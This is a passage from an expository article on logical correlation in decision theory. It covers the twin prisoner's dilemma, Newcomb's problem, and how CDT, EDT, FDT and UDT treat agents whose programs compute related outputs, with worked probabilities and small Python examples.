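# Logical correlation between agents with different source code

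## Programs, decision rules and the prisoner's dilemma between twins

Logical correlation is a concept in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. It applies to agents that are computer programs or can usefully be described as programs. A program's output is determined mathematically, so two programs can have related outputs even if they never communicate. What one program does may then be evidence about what the other does, although neither influences the other. Decision theorists disagree about how to describe this link exactly and whether an agent should take it into account when choosing.

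The topic grew out of a philosophical literature on predictors and look-alikes that began in 1969. Since 2009, much of the work has come from writers on LessWrong, an online forum, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The usual starting point is a small game between an agent and her exact copy. Explaining what is special about the copy requires a clear definition of a program.

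### Source code and function

A program is a text, called source code, that a computer follows step by step to turn an input into an output. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, on any machine that works properly. The two deterministic Python programs below each find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
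        total = total + k
    return total

def shortcut(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The program `add_up` adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The program `shortcut` multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. On the input 100, `add_up` performs a hundred additions and `shortcut` performs three operations. Both return 5050, and they agree on every other positive whole number too. The programs differ in their text and in the steps a computer takes to run them, but they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, so they compute the same mathematical function. Any function that has one program has infinitely many, if only because a programmer can rename a variable or add a line that does nothing.

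It is a logical fact that `add_up` returns 5050 on the input 100, meaning that mathematics alone settles it. This was true before anyone ran the program, though a person who has not done the sum can still be unsure of it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate the same point in *Functional Decision Theory* with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

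An agent can be described as a program by treating her situation as the input and her act as the output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that much of the later work builds on, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S. Its input X is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and its output string Y is its decision. For people, this description is an idealisation, and how much it distorts depends on the case.

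### The prisoner's dilemma and the twin

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Hofstadter credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering the game in 1950, and Albert W. Tucker with naming it. Two agents in separate rooms must each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Payoffs vary between papers, but we use the ones below throughout. The first number in each pair is agent A's payoff, and the second is agent B's.

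| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers measure how much each agent values the outcome, including any sympathy it has for the other agent. Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin version, the agents are a woman and her perfect psychological twin, who know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a more precise version with two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. If A and B run the same source code on the same input, they return the same act, so the outcomes in the table's cells with a 4 and a 0 cannot happen. Still, nothing passes between the rooms, and neither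 agent's choice causes the other's.

The twin case assumes that both agents see the same input, or at least that any differences between their inputs don't affect the decision. Without this assumption, the same deterministic program could cooperate in a room where it reads "you are agent A" and defect in a room where it reads "you are agent B".

### Newcomb's problem

The prisoner's dilemma between twins closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) brought to philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted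 that the agent would take only that box. The contents will not change after the agent chooses.

Agents who take only the opaque box can expect about $990,000, and agents who take both can expect about $11,000. But the money is in place before the choice, and whatever the prediction was, both boxes hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

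In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis claims that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. He redescribes the dilemma so that each prisoner can take a thousand dollars lying in plain view, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand alone. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he gets his million. The same is true of the player in Newcomb's problem, except that his million depends on a prediction that he will leave his own thousand alone.

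To close the remaining gap, Lewis argues that a prediction need not come in advance, so long as my choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to form a belief about me; it is enough that some process takes place whose result could support a prediction. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of me in a replica of my predicament and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or another person in the same predicament, such as my fellow prisoner. On his account, the prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side.

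The table above has the structure Lewis describes. Each agent receives 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 more for defecting, so the 3 corresponds to his million and the 1 to his thousand. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already called the prisoner's dilemma a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the two problems are the same and rejects even the "side by side" version. Logical correlation requires only the weaker claim that a predictor who runs a copy of the agent's program has, in effect, created a twin of the agent, and this seems hard to deny.

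### Four approaches to the twin

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her choice has no effect on her twin, so she treats the twin's act as fixed, though unknown. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so an agent who follows CDT defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1. Lewis endorsed defecting however certain the prisoners might be that they would decide alike.

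An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on her performing it. If she cooperates, her twin has cooperated too, and she gets 3. If she defects, her twin has also defected, and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates. To make this comparison, she must not already be certain what she will do, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. This can be a problem for a deterministic agent who knows her own source code well.

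Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent chooses an output for the mathematical function that her decision process computes. She asks "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" Her twin computes the same function, so whichever output she imagines, she imagines the twin acting on it too. Mutual defection would give her 1 and mutual cooperation would give her 3, so she cooperates. FDT agrees with EDT here, but its reasoning is closer to that of CDT, because the agent still asks what would change if something were different. She supposes a change in a logical fact rather than in her physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares formalize this with a graph that includes logical facts. At least one of the agent's suppositions must contradict mathematics, and they admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

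Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Dai's post, which tried to pull together ideas from the forum before Yudkowsky had published his timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. Dai treats the world as a large program that calls S at various places, and the agent picks the output of S that gives the best result for the whole run. In the twin case, the world calls S twice on the same input, so the output is the same in both rooms. Cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

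UDT gets its name from ranking options by the beliefs an agent held before she observed anything. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best by those beliefs, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Dai's first version chose an output for each observation separately, and he later noticed that such an agent could fail to coordinate with herself. In the LessWrong entry's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of her that saw the other side of the coin answers differently. An agent who chooses each answer separately can get stuck on $10 if she expects her other self to say $10. An agent who chooses one policy for both sides of the coin takes the $20. In the plain twin case there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just an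 act, and choosing a whole policy makes no difference.

### Like reasoners who are not copies

The idea that agents who reason alike will make the same decision is older than FDT and UDT. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) called a group of thinkers superrational if each is rational, each relies on the others to be rational, each relies on the others to rely on this, and so on. Such thinkers notice that their situation is symmetric and conclude that the same choice is rational for all of them. This leaves only two possible outcomes, everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and each thinker prefers the first.

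Hofstadter knew that this sounds like magic, and he answered with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without either influencing the other. Suppose the girl first writes 49, then checks her work and corrects it to 39. She now expects to find 39 on the boy's paper as well, though her correction has changed nothing on it.

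He also tested the argument on people, by offering twenty friends a one-round prisoner's dilemma against all the others for real money. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would earn $5 and leave the cooperator nothing. He hoped all twenty would cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector collected $43 and each cooperator $15. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another cooperated because he did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter put the result down to his friends' failure to see the argument. Another reading, less favorable to the argument, is that bright people who face the same letter are not much like two children doing long division, because they do not agree on a method and so have no single answer to reach.

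The puzzle does not require the two agents to be exactly alike. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches one's act only 90 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in the table above, and a probability q that the other agent matches whatever one does, an agent who follows EDT values cooperating at 3q and defecting at 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. Cooperating has the higher value once q exceeds two-thirds, and at 90 per cent it is worth 2.7, against 1.3 for defecting. Because the million in Lewis's version is so much larger than the thousand, he found that EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the average estimated reliability of the replica exceeds 0.5005.

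To do these calculations, the agent must already know the chance of a match. For identical twins she knows it from the set-up, but for any other pair of programs she has to estimate it, and comparing their source code is a poor guide. The programs `add_up` and `shortcut` have almost no lines in common, yet they agree on every positive whole number. On the input −3, which neither was written for, `add_up` returns 0 and `shortcut` returns 3. A programmer could also copy an agent's source code word for word and add one instruction at the end that swaps "cooperate" and "defect". The two programs would then have nearly identical code, but their outputs would never match. This leaves open how the agent should choose when the program in the other room is similar to hers but not the same.

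## What it means for two agents' choices to be logically correlated

Writers on the subject often say that the outputs of two similar but not identical programs are logically correlated. Taken literally, the phrase is puzzling, because correlation ordinarily relates quantities that vary, as when taller people tend to weigh more. If A's and B's programs are deterministic, their outputs in this game are two constants, and constants do not vary together.

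### Correlation in a reasoner's beliefs

Logical correlation is usually understood as a feature of the beliefs of a reasoner who has not yet computed both agents' outputs. Suppose that A's program cooperates if the millionth decimal digit of π is even, and B's cooperates if that same digit is less than 5. Logic fixes the digit, and so fixes both outputs, but a reasoner who has not worked it out may treat the ten possible digits as equally likely. Of the five even digits, three (0, 2 and 4) make B cooperate. Of the five odd digits, only two (1 and 3) do. The reasoner gives B a 60 per cent chance of cooperating if A cooperates and a 40 per cent chance if A defects, so learning that A cooperated would be mild evidence that B did too.

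This gives a definition. Let P stand for the reasoner's probabilities. The two outputs are positively correlated for her if

P(A cooperates and B cooperates) > P(A cooperates) × P(B cooperates).

They are negatively correlated if the left side is smaller, and independent if the two sides are equal. In the π example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The correlation is logical if it comes from the mathematics of the programs and not from a causal link between the choices.

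On this definition, whether two programs are logically correlated depends on who is reasoning about them. Someone who has looked up the digit knows both acts, so her probabilities are all 0 or 1, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the programs are not correlated for her. They are still correlated for someone who has not looked it up. In a decision problem, the relevant reasoner is usually agent A herself, who does not know her own output while she is still deliberating.

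One could also make the outputs vary by running both programs on many inputs and counting how often they agree. For example, `add_up` and `shortcut` agree on every positive whole number but disagree on −3. This count is an ordinary statistic about two functions, and it may be a good reason to assign one probability rather than another. But A faces a single input, and if she knows something special about it, such as that it is negative, she should set the overall count aside. How she should assign probabilities in general is a separate, hard problem.

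### How much correlation is enough

Suppose agent A, facing the prisoner's dilemma, has these beliefs about what she and B will do.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each agent cooperates with probability 0.5. If their acts were independent, both would cooperate with probability 0.25, but A assigns mutual cooperation a probability of 0.4, so the correlation is positive. The chance that B cooperates if A does is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. B cooperates while A defects with probability 0.5 minus 0.4, or 0.1, so the chance that B cooperates if A defects is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2.

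With the payoffs from the previous section, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, to an agent who follows EDT. Defecting is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6, so she cooperates. If she thought the two acts were independent, she would assign a probability of 0.5 to B cooperating whatever she did. Cooperating would then be worth 1.5 and defecting 2.5, so she would defect. An agent who follows CDT also calculates 1.5 and 2.5, even if she believes every number in the table, because she treats B's act as fixed.

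The general condition is easy to derive. Let r be the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, and s the probability that B cooperates if A defects. Cooperating is worth 3r. Defecting is worth 4s + (1 − s), which simplifies to 3s + 1. Cooperating is therefore worth more exactly when

r − s > 1/3.

The gap is 0.6 in the table. In the π example it is only 0.2, which is too small to favor cooperation, since cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.2. If B matches A's act with probability q whatever A does, then r = q and s = 1 − q, and the condition becomes the earlier requirement that q exceed two-thirds.

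A's better choice depends only on the gap between r and s, not on how likely B is to cooperate overall. If r is 0.95 and s is 0.7, B will probably cooperate whatever A does, but A does better to defect, with an expected payoff of 3.1 rather than 2.85. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.05, B will probably defect whatever A does, but A does better to cooperate, with an expected payoff of 1.2 rather than 1.15.

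The gap has to exceed one-third because defecting gains A 1 whatever B does, while B's cooperation is worth 3 to A. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting then gains $1,000 and the other twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, so the gap only has to exceed 0.001. For an opponent who matches with probability q, q has to exceed 0.5005, the figure Lewis found for Newcomb's problem.

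The gap also differs from the amount by which the joint probability exceeds the product. If A cooperates with probability p, the gap equals that excess divided by p(1 − p). In the table the excess is 0.15, and 0.15 divided by 0.25 gives 0.6. If an agent is already 95 per cent sure that she will cooperate, an excess of only 0.02 gives a gap of about 0.42. So an agent who is nearly certain of her own act can have reason to cooperate under EDT even when her beliefs make the two acts look almost uncorrelated. Her verdict then depends on how she would expect B to act in a case that she considers very unlikely, and a small error in that estimate can reverse the verdict.

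A correlation can also be strong and negative. If A plays against a copy of her own program with an added instruction that swaps cooperating and defecting, r is 0 and s is 1. An agent who follows EDT then values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 4, so the correlation gives her no reason to cooperate, even though it is as strong as the correlation between twins.

### Causes, coincidences and shared signals

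The same table of probabilities could also describe a case without logical correlation. If A sent her decision to B through an unreliable messenger, and B copied whatever he heard, A might again put B's chance of cooperating at 0.8 or 0.2, depending on her choice. A's choice would then causally influence B's, so even CDT would recommend that she cooperate. The probabilities alone therefore don't determine whether a correlation is logical, which also depends on why the correlation holds.

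A logical correlation is hardest to distinguish from a physical common cause, an earlier event that affected both agents. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, separates the two with a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. In a contrasting case with a physical common cause, someone on Earth posts an envelope to each planet with the same message inside. You can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the one on Mars. But if you watched the sender write the message, opening one envelope gives you no further evidence about the other, so the message is said to screen off the envelopes from each other.

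Now suppose you know the exact initial state of both calculators but have not done the multiplication. By the ordinary rules of causal reasoning, your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other, because you already know everything in their shared past. Yet if the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, before any light could pass between them. Yudkowsky infers that your beliefs must contain another common factor, your uncertainty about the product itself. He adds that if the transistors were slightly unreliable, and two of three calculators showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would treat the displays as three pieces of evidence about one correct answer.

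A critic could reply that the ordinary rules have not failed, because they are rules for a reasoner who draws every consequence of what she knows. Such a reasoner would deduce 56,088 from the initial state without looking at either display, so she would have no uncertainty and the displays would not be correlated for her. This seems right, but it supports the definition above, on which logical correlation exists only for reasoners who have not drawn all those consequences, and no actual reasoner has done so for most programs.

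The calculator example also suggests a practical test. The correlation between two programs' outputs is logical if one output would still be evidence about the other for a reasoner who knows both programs' source code and inputs, knows that no messages pass between them, and has not yet computed anything. The correlation in the envelope example fails this test. So does the correlation between two agents whose programmers attended the same school, if it comes only from the reasoner's uncertainty about which programs the agents run.

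Outputs can be correlated even without a shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that all calculators on Earth probably owe something to the same historical events, but they also imagine finding two working calculators on different sides of the universe. One might then suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, and the explanation would be mathematical.

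Coincidence is easier to rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Seeing that these two match gives no reason to expect the next pair of calculators to match.

Game theory has a concept with a similar name, correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A standard example is the game of chicken, in which two players each either dare or give way. If both dare, each gets 0. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one dares, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. Before play, a third party draws one of three equally likely cards and tells each player only her own instruction. On one card both players give way, and on each of the others a different player dares while her opponent gives way. A player told to give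 way thinks her opponent is equally likely to do either, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring. A player told to dare knows that her opponent will give way, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by giving way. Neither has a reason to disobey, and each gets 5 on average.

The players' acts are correlated because of the card, and anyone who sees the card learns nothing more about one player by watching the other. A player who considers disobeying also reasons differently from a logically correlated agent, because she assumes that her opponent will follow instructions regardless. Suppose a third party used the 0.4 and 0.1 table to send instructions in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent told to cooperate would expect 2.4 from obeying, but 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4, from defecting. She would disobey, and no signal could get such players to cooperate, because defecting always yields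 1 more. When the correlation is logical, there is no instruction to disobey, and A's own choice is evidence about B. If A defects, the chance that B cooperates is 0.2.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares base FDT on subjunctive dependence, a relation between the systems themselves rather than a correlation in anyone's beliefs. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function, so if its output had been different, both would have behaved differently. The two calculators computing 6288 + 1048 both subjunctively depend on the sum, whereas the two pink calculators do not subjunctively depend on anything that determines their color.

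Correlation and subjunctive dependence often occur together, but they differ in several ways. Once someone has read 7336 off both displays, she has no uncertainty left and the outputs are no longer correlated for her, but the calculators still depend on the same sum. Correlation is also symmetrical, so if A's act is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about A's, whereas subjunctive dependence runs from each system to the function. Yudkowsky and Soares attach little weight to this. Their footnote says that they speak of a function only to simplify the exposition and take no position on whether such logical objects exist.

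Subjunctive dependence also includes ordinary causation. In another of their examples, a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down what it shows. What she writes depends causally on the display, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. Logical correlation, as defined here, excludes causal links between the choices.

The most troublesome difference is one of degree. Two systems either compute the same function or do not, but FDT has to deal with predictors who are right 99 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function rather than literally implementing it. If the representation is imperfect, or if the agent behaves partly at random, they hold that the interdependence weakens but does not disappear. They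 compare this to seeing 7336 on one calculator and being fairly sure that another given the same problem shows the same number, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. This evidential explanation accounts for why an observer's confidence comes in degrees, but not for what it means for one system to depend partly on a function.

In the π example, A's program checks whether a digit is even and B's checks whether it is less than 5. The programs therefore compute different functions, though both compute the digit and depend on the result. Suppose the digit is 4, so both agents cooperate. If A had defected, the digit would have had to be odd, but the definition gives no way to choose between 3, which would leave B cooperating, and 5, which would make B defect. A reasoner that assigns equal probability to the five odd digits can say that B would cooperate with probability 0.4.

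A sceptic on the forum objected that subjunctive dependence gets the order of explanation backwards. He argued that a physical system behaves as it does for physical reasons, and its behavior determines which function describes it. A person's brain, for example, came from evolution and upbringing, not from someone building it to implement a chosen function. Defenders of FDT answer that the theory involves no backward causation, just as two calculators both show 4 for 2 + 2 without either affecting the other. This is correct but doesn't fully meet the objection, which is about whether a function can explain a physical system's behavior at all. Someone who works only with correlation in beliefs can leave that question open, because one output is evidence about another either way.

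She can also avoid the mathematically false suppositions that FDT requires. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under such a supposition. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in this problem. Such agents are possible, even if some of them do not follow FDT, so the supposition is contingent. Schwarz suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares rule it out because they assume that an agent who follows FDT is certain that she does, and remains certain under every supposition.

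Dai seems closer to the view based on beliefs. According to LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, Soares recalls that Dai does not endorse FDT's graph-based treatment. Dai hopes to derive these suppositions by conditioning, as EDT does, on probabilities that cover logical facts. If that works, a good theory of logical correlation might make a separate notion of subjunctive dependence unnecessary.

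### Changing the source code

A contributor to the forum tried to define subjunctive dependence without mentioning a shared function. He proposed that a predictor subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that the predictor relies on correlations that choosing different source code for the agent could not break.

The proposal handles a predictor who looks only at eye color. Suppose that 99 per cent of brown-eyed people take one box in Newcomb's problem and 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both, so that eye color alone predicts choices very well. A designer could still give a brown-eyed agent code that takes both boxes, and the predictor would fill the opaque box anyway. This breaks the correlation, so the prediction does not depend on the agent in the relevant sense, and the agent should take both boxes. If the predictor instead simulates whatever code the agent runs, the designer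 cannot break the correlation, because giving the agent code that takes both boxes would also make the predictor leave the opaque box empty.

The contributor thought his definition also covered a case that Yudkowsky and Soares had missed, in which a predictor never runs the agent's function but infers from her past behavior what kind of code she has. A published reply disputes this with the example of a predictor who has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times and fills the opaque box if she took one box in more than half of the games. The predictor has no model of the agent, but her decision function produced the earlier choices, which caused the prediction, and will also produce her present choice. The prediction therefore depends indirectly on the function, so the original definition already covers the case. The contributor largely conceded the point but still thought his version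 gave better guidance to an agent who can revise her strategy between games.

The reply describes how an agent could exploit this predictor over a long series of games by taking one box in slightly more than half of them and both boxes in the rest. The predictor would fill the opaque box every time, and the agent's average winnings would approach $1,000,500. To do this, her decision function must take the record of past games as input and return different acts for different records. Her past and present selves then compute the same function but can make different choices, and the prediction doesn't indicate what she will do in a particular game.

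The twin prisoner's dilemma is a more serious problem for the proposal. If a designer rewrites only A's source code, B acts as before. The correlation breaks, so by this test neither twin depends on the other, even though the twins are the standard example of subjunctive dependence. One could stipulate that the designer chooses the code before anyone copies it, so that both twins receive it, but then the shared code is a physical common cause. The contributor was happy with that result. He regarded subjunctive dependence as an ordinary correlation that arises from the source code, and FDT as the result of using causal reasoning to choose an agent's code before a game starts. This accounts for copies and simulations, but not for human and alien calculators, since no designer's choice affects both calculators.

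Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT that has the same problem. In the variant, an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and copies whichever function would do best. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted the function she really uses. For the variant to give the answer Yudkowsky and Soares want, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as though it behaved like the new one, which is the impossible supposition the variant was meant to avoid. Defenders of FDT also want it to guide people, who cannot choose their source code. Asking what would happen if the code changed is a good way to expose correlations like the one with eye color, but it does not define the dependence that remains.

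### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "logical correlation" came into use in forum discussions in 2009 and 2010, many of them involving Wei Dai. In his 2009 post on a new decision theory, Dai had written about the logical consequences of a choice. If another program always returns the same output as the agent's program S, S's choice has consequences for everything that uses the other program. He also mentioned looser relations, such as a program that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on some inputs but not others. He left estimating these consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and did not specify how it would work.

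Dai objected when others soon began to speak of logical correlations between agents as if they understood them. He wrote that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a simple mathematical statement, and asked how anyone could then calculate the correlation between two agents that were neither identical nor easy to prove equivalent. Yudkowsky answered that people reason under logical uncertainty all the time, apparently with good results, but admitted that he had no formal theory of it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists "computations uncertainly correlated to other computations" among the things his theory could not yet handle.

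Dai then described a game that shows how fragile the correlation is. Two imperfectly correlated agents play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to predict the first agent's move by simulating it. The second agent is then certain of that move, so its own choice is no longer correlated with it, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. Both would have done better if the second agent had known less. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

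In 2010 Dai published another example, in which an agent is copied. One copy learns that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Without communicating, each picks one of two options, and each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing otherwise. Dai argued that an agent who considered only the correlation between the copies could not solve this. If each copy thinks the other will match her with probability m whatever she picks, each option has an expected value of 10(1 − m) dollars, so the correlation gives her no reason to prefer either. If both copies break the tie in the same way, they get nothing. This failure of coordination led Dai to have the agent choose a whole policy.

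One commenter reasonably complained that he did not know what "logical correlation" meant, since a correlation normally holds between variables and Dai had not said what they were. On the definition given above, the variables are the program's outputs on input 1 and input 2, as they appear to a copy that has computed neither. In the same discussion, Dai said people had suggested that agents could become logically correlated by running the same source code or by predicting each other, but that he did not see how prediction could do it.

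## How agents with different source code come to be correlated

Two programs can share no lines of code and still be strong evidence about each other. The strength of that evidence depends on how the programs are connected mathematically and how much of the connection the reasoner has noticed. The cases below run roughly from the tightest connection to the loosest. In most of them, agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading the same positive whole number n on their doors.

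### Different text, same function

A programmer can turn `add_up` and `shortcut` into agents by having each cooperate when the sum from 1 to n is even.

```
def agent_a(n):
    return "cooperate" if add_up(n) % 2 == 0 else "defect"

def agent_b(n):
    return "cooperate" if shortcut(n) % 2 == 0 else "defect"
```

These agents return the same act for every positive n. A reasoner who knows this but has not worked out the sum is certain that B will cooperate if A cooperates and defect if A defects, so for her the correlation is as strong as between identical twins. A reasoner who has not noticed the equivalence may see two unrelated calculations and treat the acts as independent.

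### Agreement on one input

Agent A faces only one n, so B does not have to match her everywhere. Suppose B runs this program instead.

```
def agent_c(n):
    if n > 1000:
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate" if n % 4 in (0, 3) else "defect"
```

The sum from 1 to n is even exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 4. So `agent_c` matches `agent_a` for every n up to 1000 but often doesn't for larger n. If the number on the door is 100, the mismatches above 1000 don't matter, and the correlation is perfect for anyone who knows the remainder rule.

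Two programs can also agree on an input by accident. For example, a program that always cooperates agrees with `agent_a` on input 100, because `agent_a` also cooperates there. But a reasoner can predict what the always-cooperating program will do without learning anything about `agent_a`. The choice `agent_a` makes is therefore no evidence about what the other program will do, and `agent_a` does better to defect.

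*Logical Correlation*, a LessWrong post, describes a case between these two. A program returns the same outputs as an agent on some inputs, but for completely different reasons, so that a slight change of input would make its output radically different. The post treats such a program as only weakly correlated with the agent, and proposes a measure that compares how programs reach their outputs as well as the outputs themselves. It models each program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and records the tape after every step. The score is

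d + 1 − e^(−D),

where d is the distance between the two outputs, and D adds up the distances between the two tapes at matching steps, counting back from the end. Earlier steps can count for less. A low score means a high correlation. If each output is a single bit, two programs with the same output always score below 1, and with D at 0.5 they score about 0.39. Two programs with different outputs score at least 1, however alike their workings.

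The post admits that this is premature formalisation. For example, if one program moves left along the tape wherever another moves right, the formula rates them as very different, though they do the same thing in mirror image. A more basic problem is that nobody can calculate the score without running both programs, and someone who has run both has no uncertainty left for a correlation to reduce. As an alternative, the post suggests starting both programs from many different tapes and measuring how much one program's history reveals about the other's. An agent would still have to judge how typical her own input is, as she would with a count of how often two programs agree.

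### Shared subroutines and models

A subroutine is a piece of code that a larger program calls to do a particular job. Suppose A is a chess program and B gives tax advice, but both pass any prisoner's dilemma to the same subroutine. That subroutine can determine both programs' choices, even though almost all of their code differs.

The strength of this correlation depends on how reliably the subroutine determines the agents' actions. Suppose A always follows it, while B follows it with probability w and otherwise cooperates with probability c for unrelated reasons. If A cooperates, B cooperates with probability w + (1 − w)c. If A defects, B cooperates with probability (1 − w)c. The difference is w, so with the usual payoffs an agent who follows EDT cooperates when w exceeds one-third. This result does not depend on what proportion of their code the two programs share.

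A commenter on *Logical Correlation* thinks that programs almost never control each other and coordinate mainly by agreeing to follow a third program, which the commenter calls a contract, before either has worked out what it will return. Social norms would be contracts in this sense, each weakly influencing many people's decisions. This seems a good description of agents who can read each other's code, but it doesn't explain how agents who can't would settle on the same contract.

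One program may also contain a model of the other. In an example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a short Python program that calls the agent's code S in one branch and a function `Omega_Predict` in the other. He leaves the contents of `Omega_Predict` open, because the agent has to look inside it and judge how accurate it is. If her paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by g, then a policy of paying, judged before the toss, costs her an expected $50 and gains her an expected $5,000g. She should pay if g exceeds 0.01, which even a poor model of her might achieve.

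If B's program contains a model of A, their acts are correlated only if B's act depends on the model's output, as Omega's payment does. An opponent who simulates A perfectly but defects regardless of the result is not correlated with her. Simulation also works in only one direction at a time. If A runs B's program to find out what B will do, and B's program runs A's, neither run finishes. Agents who want their acts to depend on each other's therefore need another method, and some use proofs.

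Many predictors don't model the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. As with eye color, FDT seems to treat this correlation as a mere statistical regularity and to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that no sharp line separates such regularities from proper predictions. He imagines gradually changing a simple physical process to make it more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one, which he finds very implausible.

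A defender of FDT replied that every decision theory has such switching points, since a tiny change in expected value can alter which act is best. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. FDT's advice then switches where the dependence becomes strong enough to outweigh the thousand dollars, just as an EDT agent's choice switches when the gap in the prisoner's dilemma passes one-third. But if two systems either compute the same function or do not, the dependence itself appears all at once somewhere in MacAskill's series, and the reply includes no reason why it appears there.

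### Rough versions of one rule, and similar histories

Two programs can also be correlated because both approximate the same ideal rule. Suppose the ideal rule is to cooperate if n is prime, and each program approximates it with a quick test.

```
def rough_a(n):
    return "cooperate" if pow(2, n - 1, n) == 1 else "defect"

def rough_b(n):
    return "cooperate" if pow(3, n - 1, n) == 1 else "defect"
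```

The program `rough_a` tests whether a number n is prime by checking whether 2^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and `rough_b` does the same with 3 in place of 2. By Fermat's little theorem, every prime above 3 passes both tests. A few composite numbers also pass one of them, such as 341 for `rough_a` and 91 for `rough_b`. Between 4 and 1000, the programs disagree on only nine numbers.

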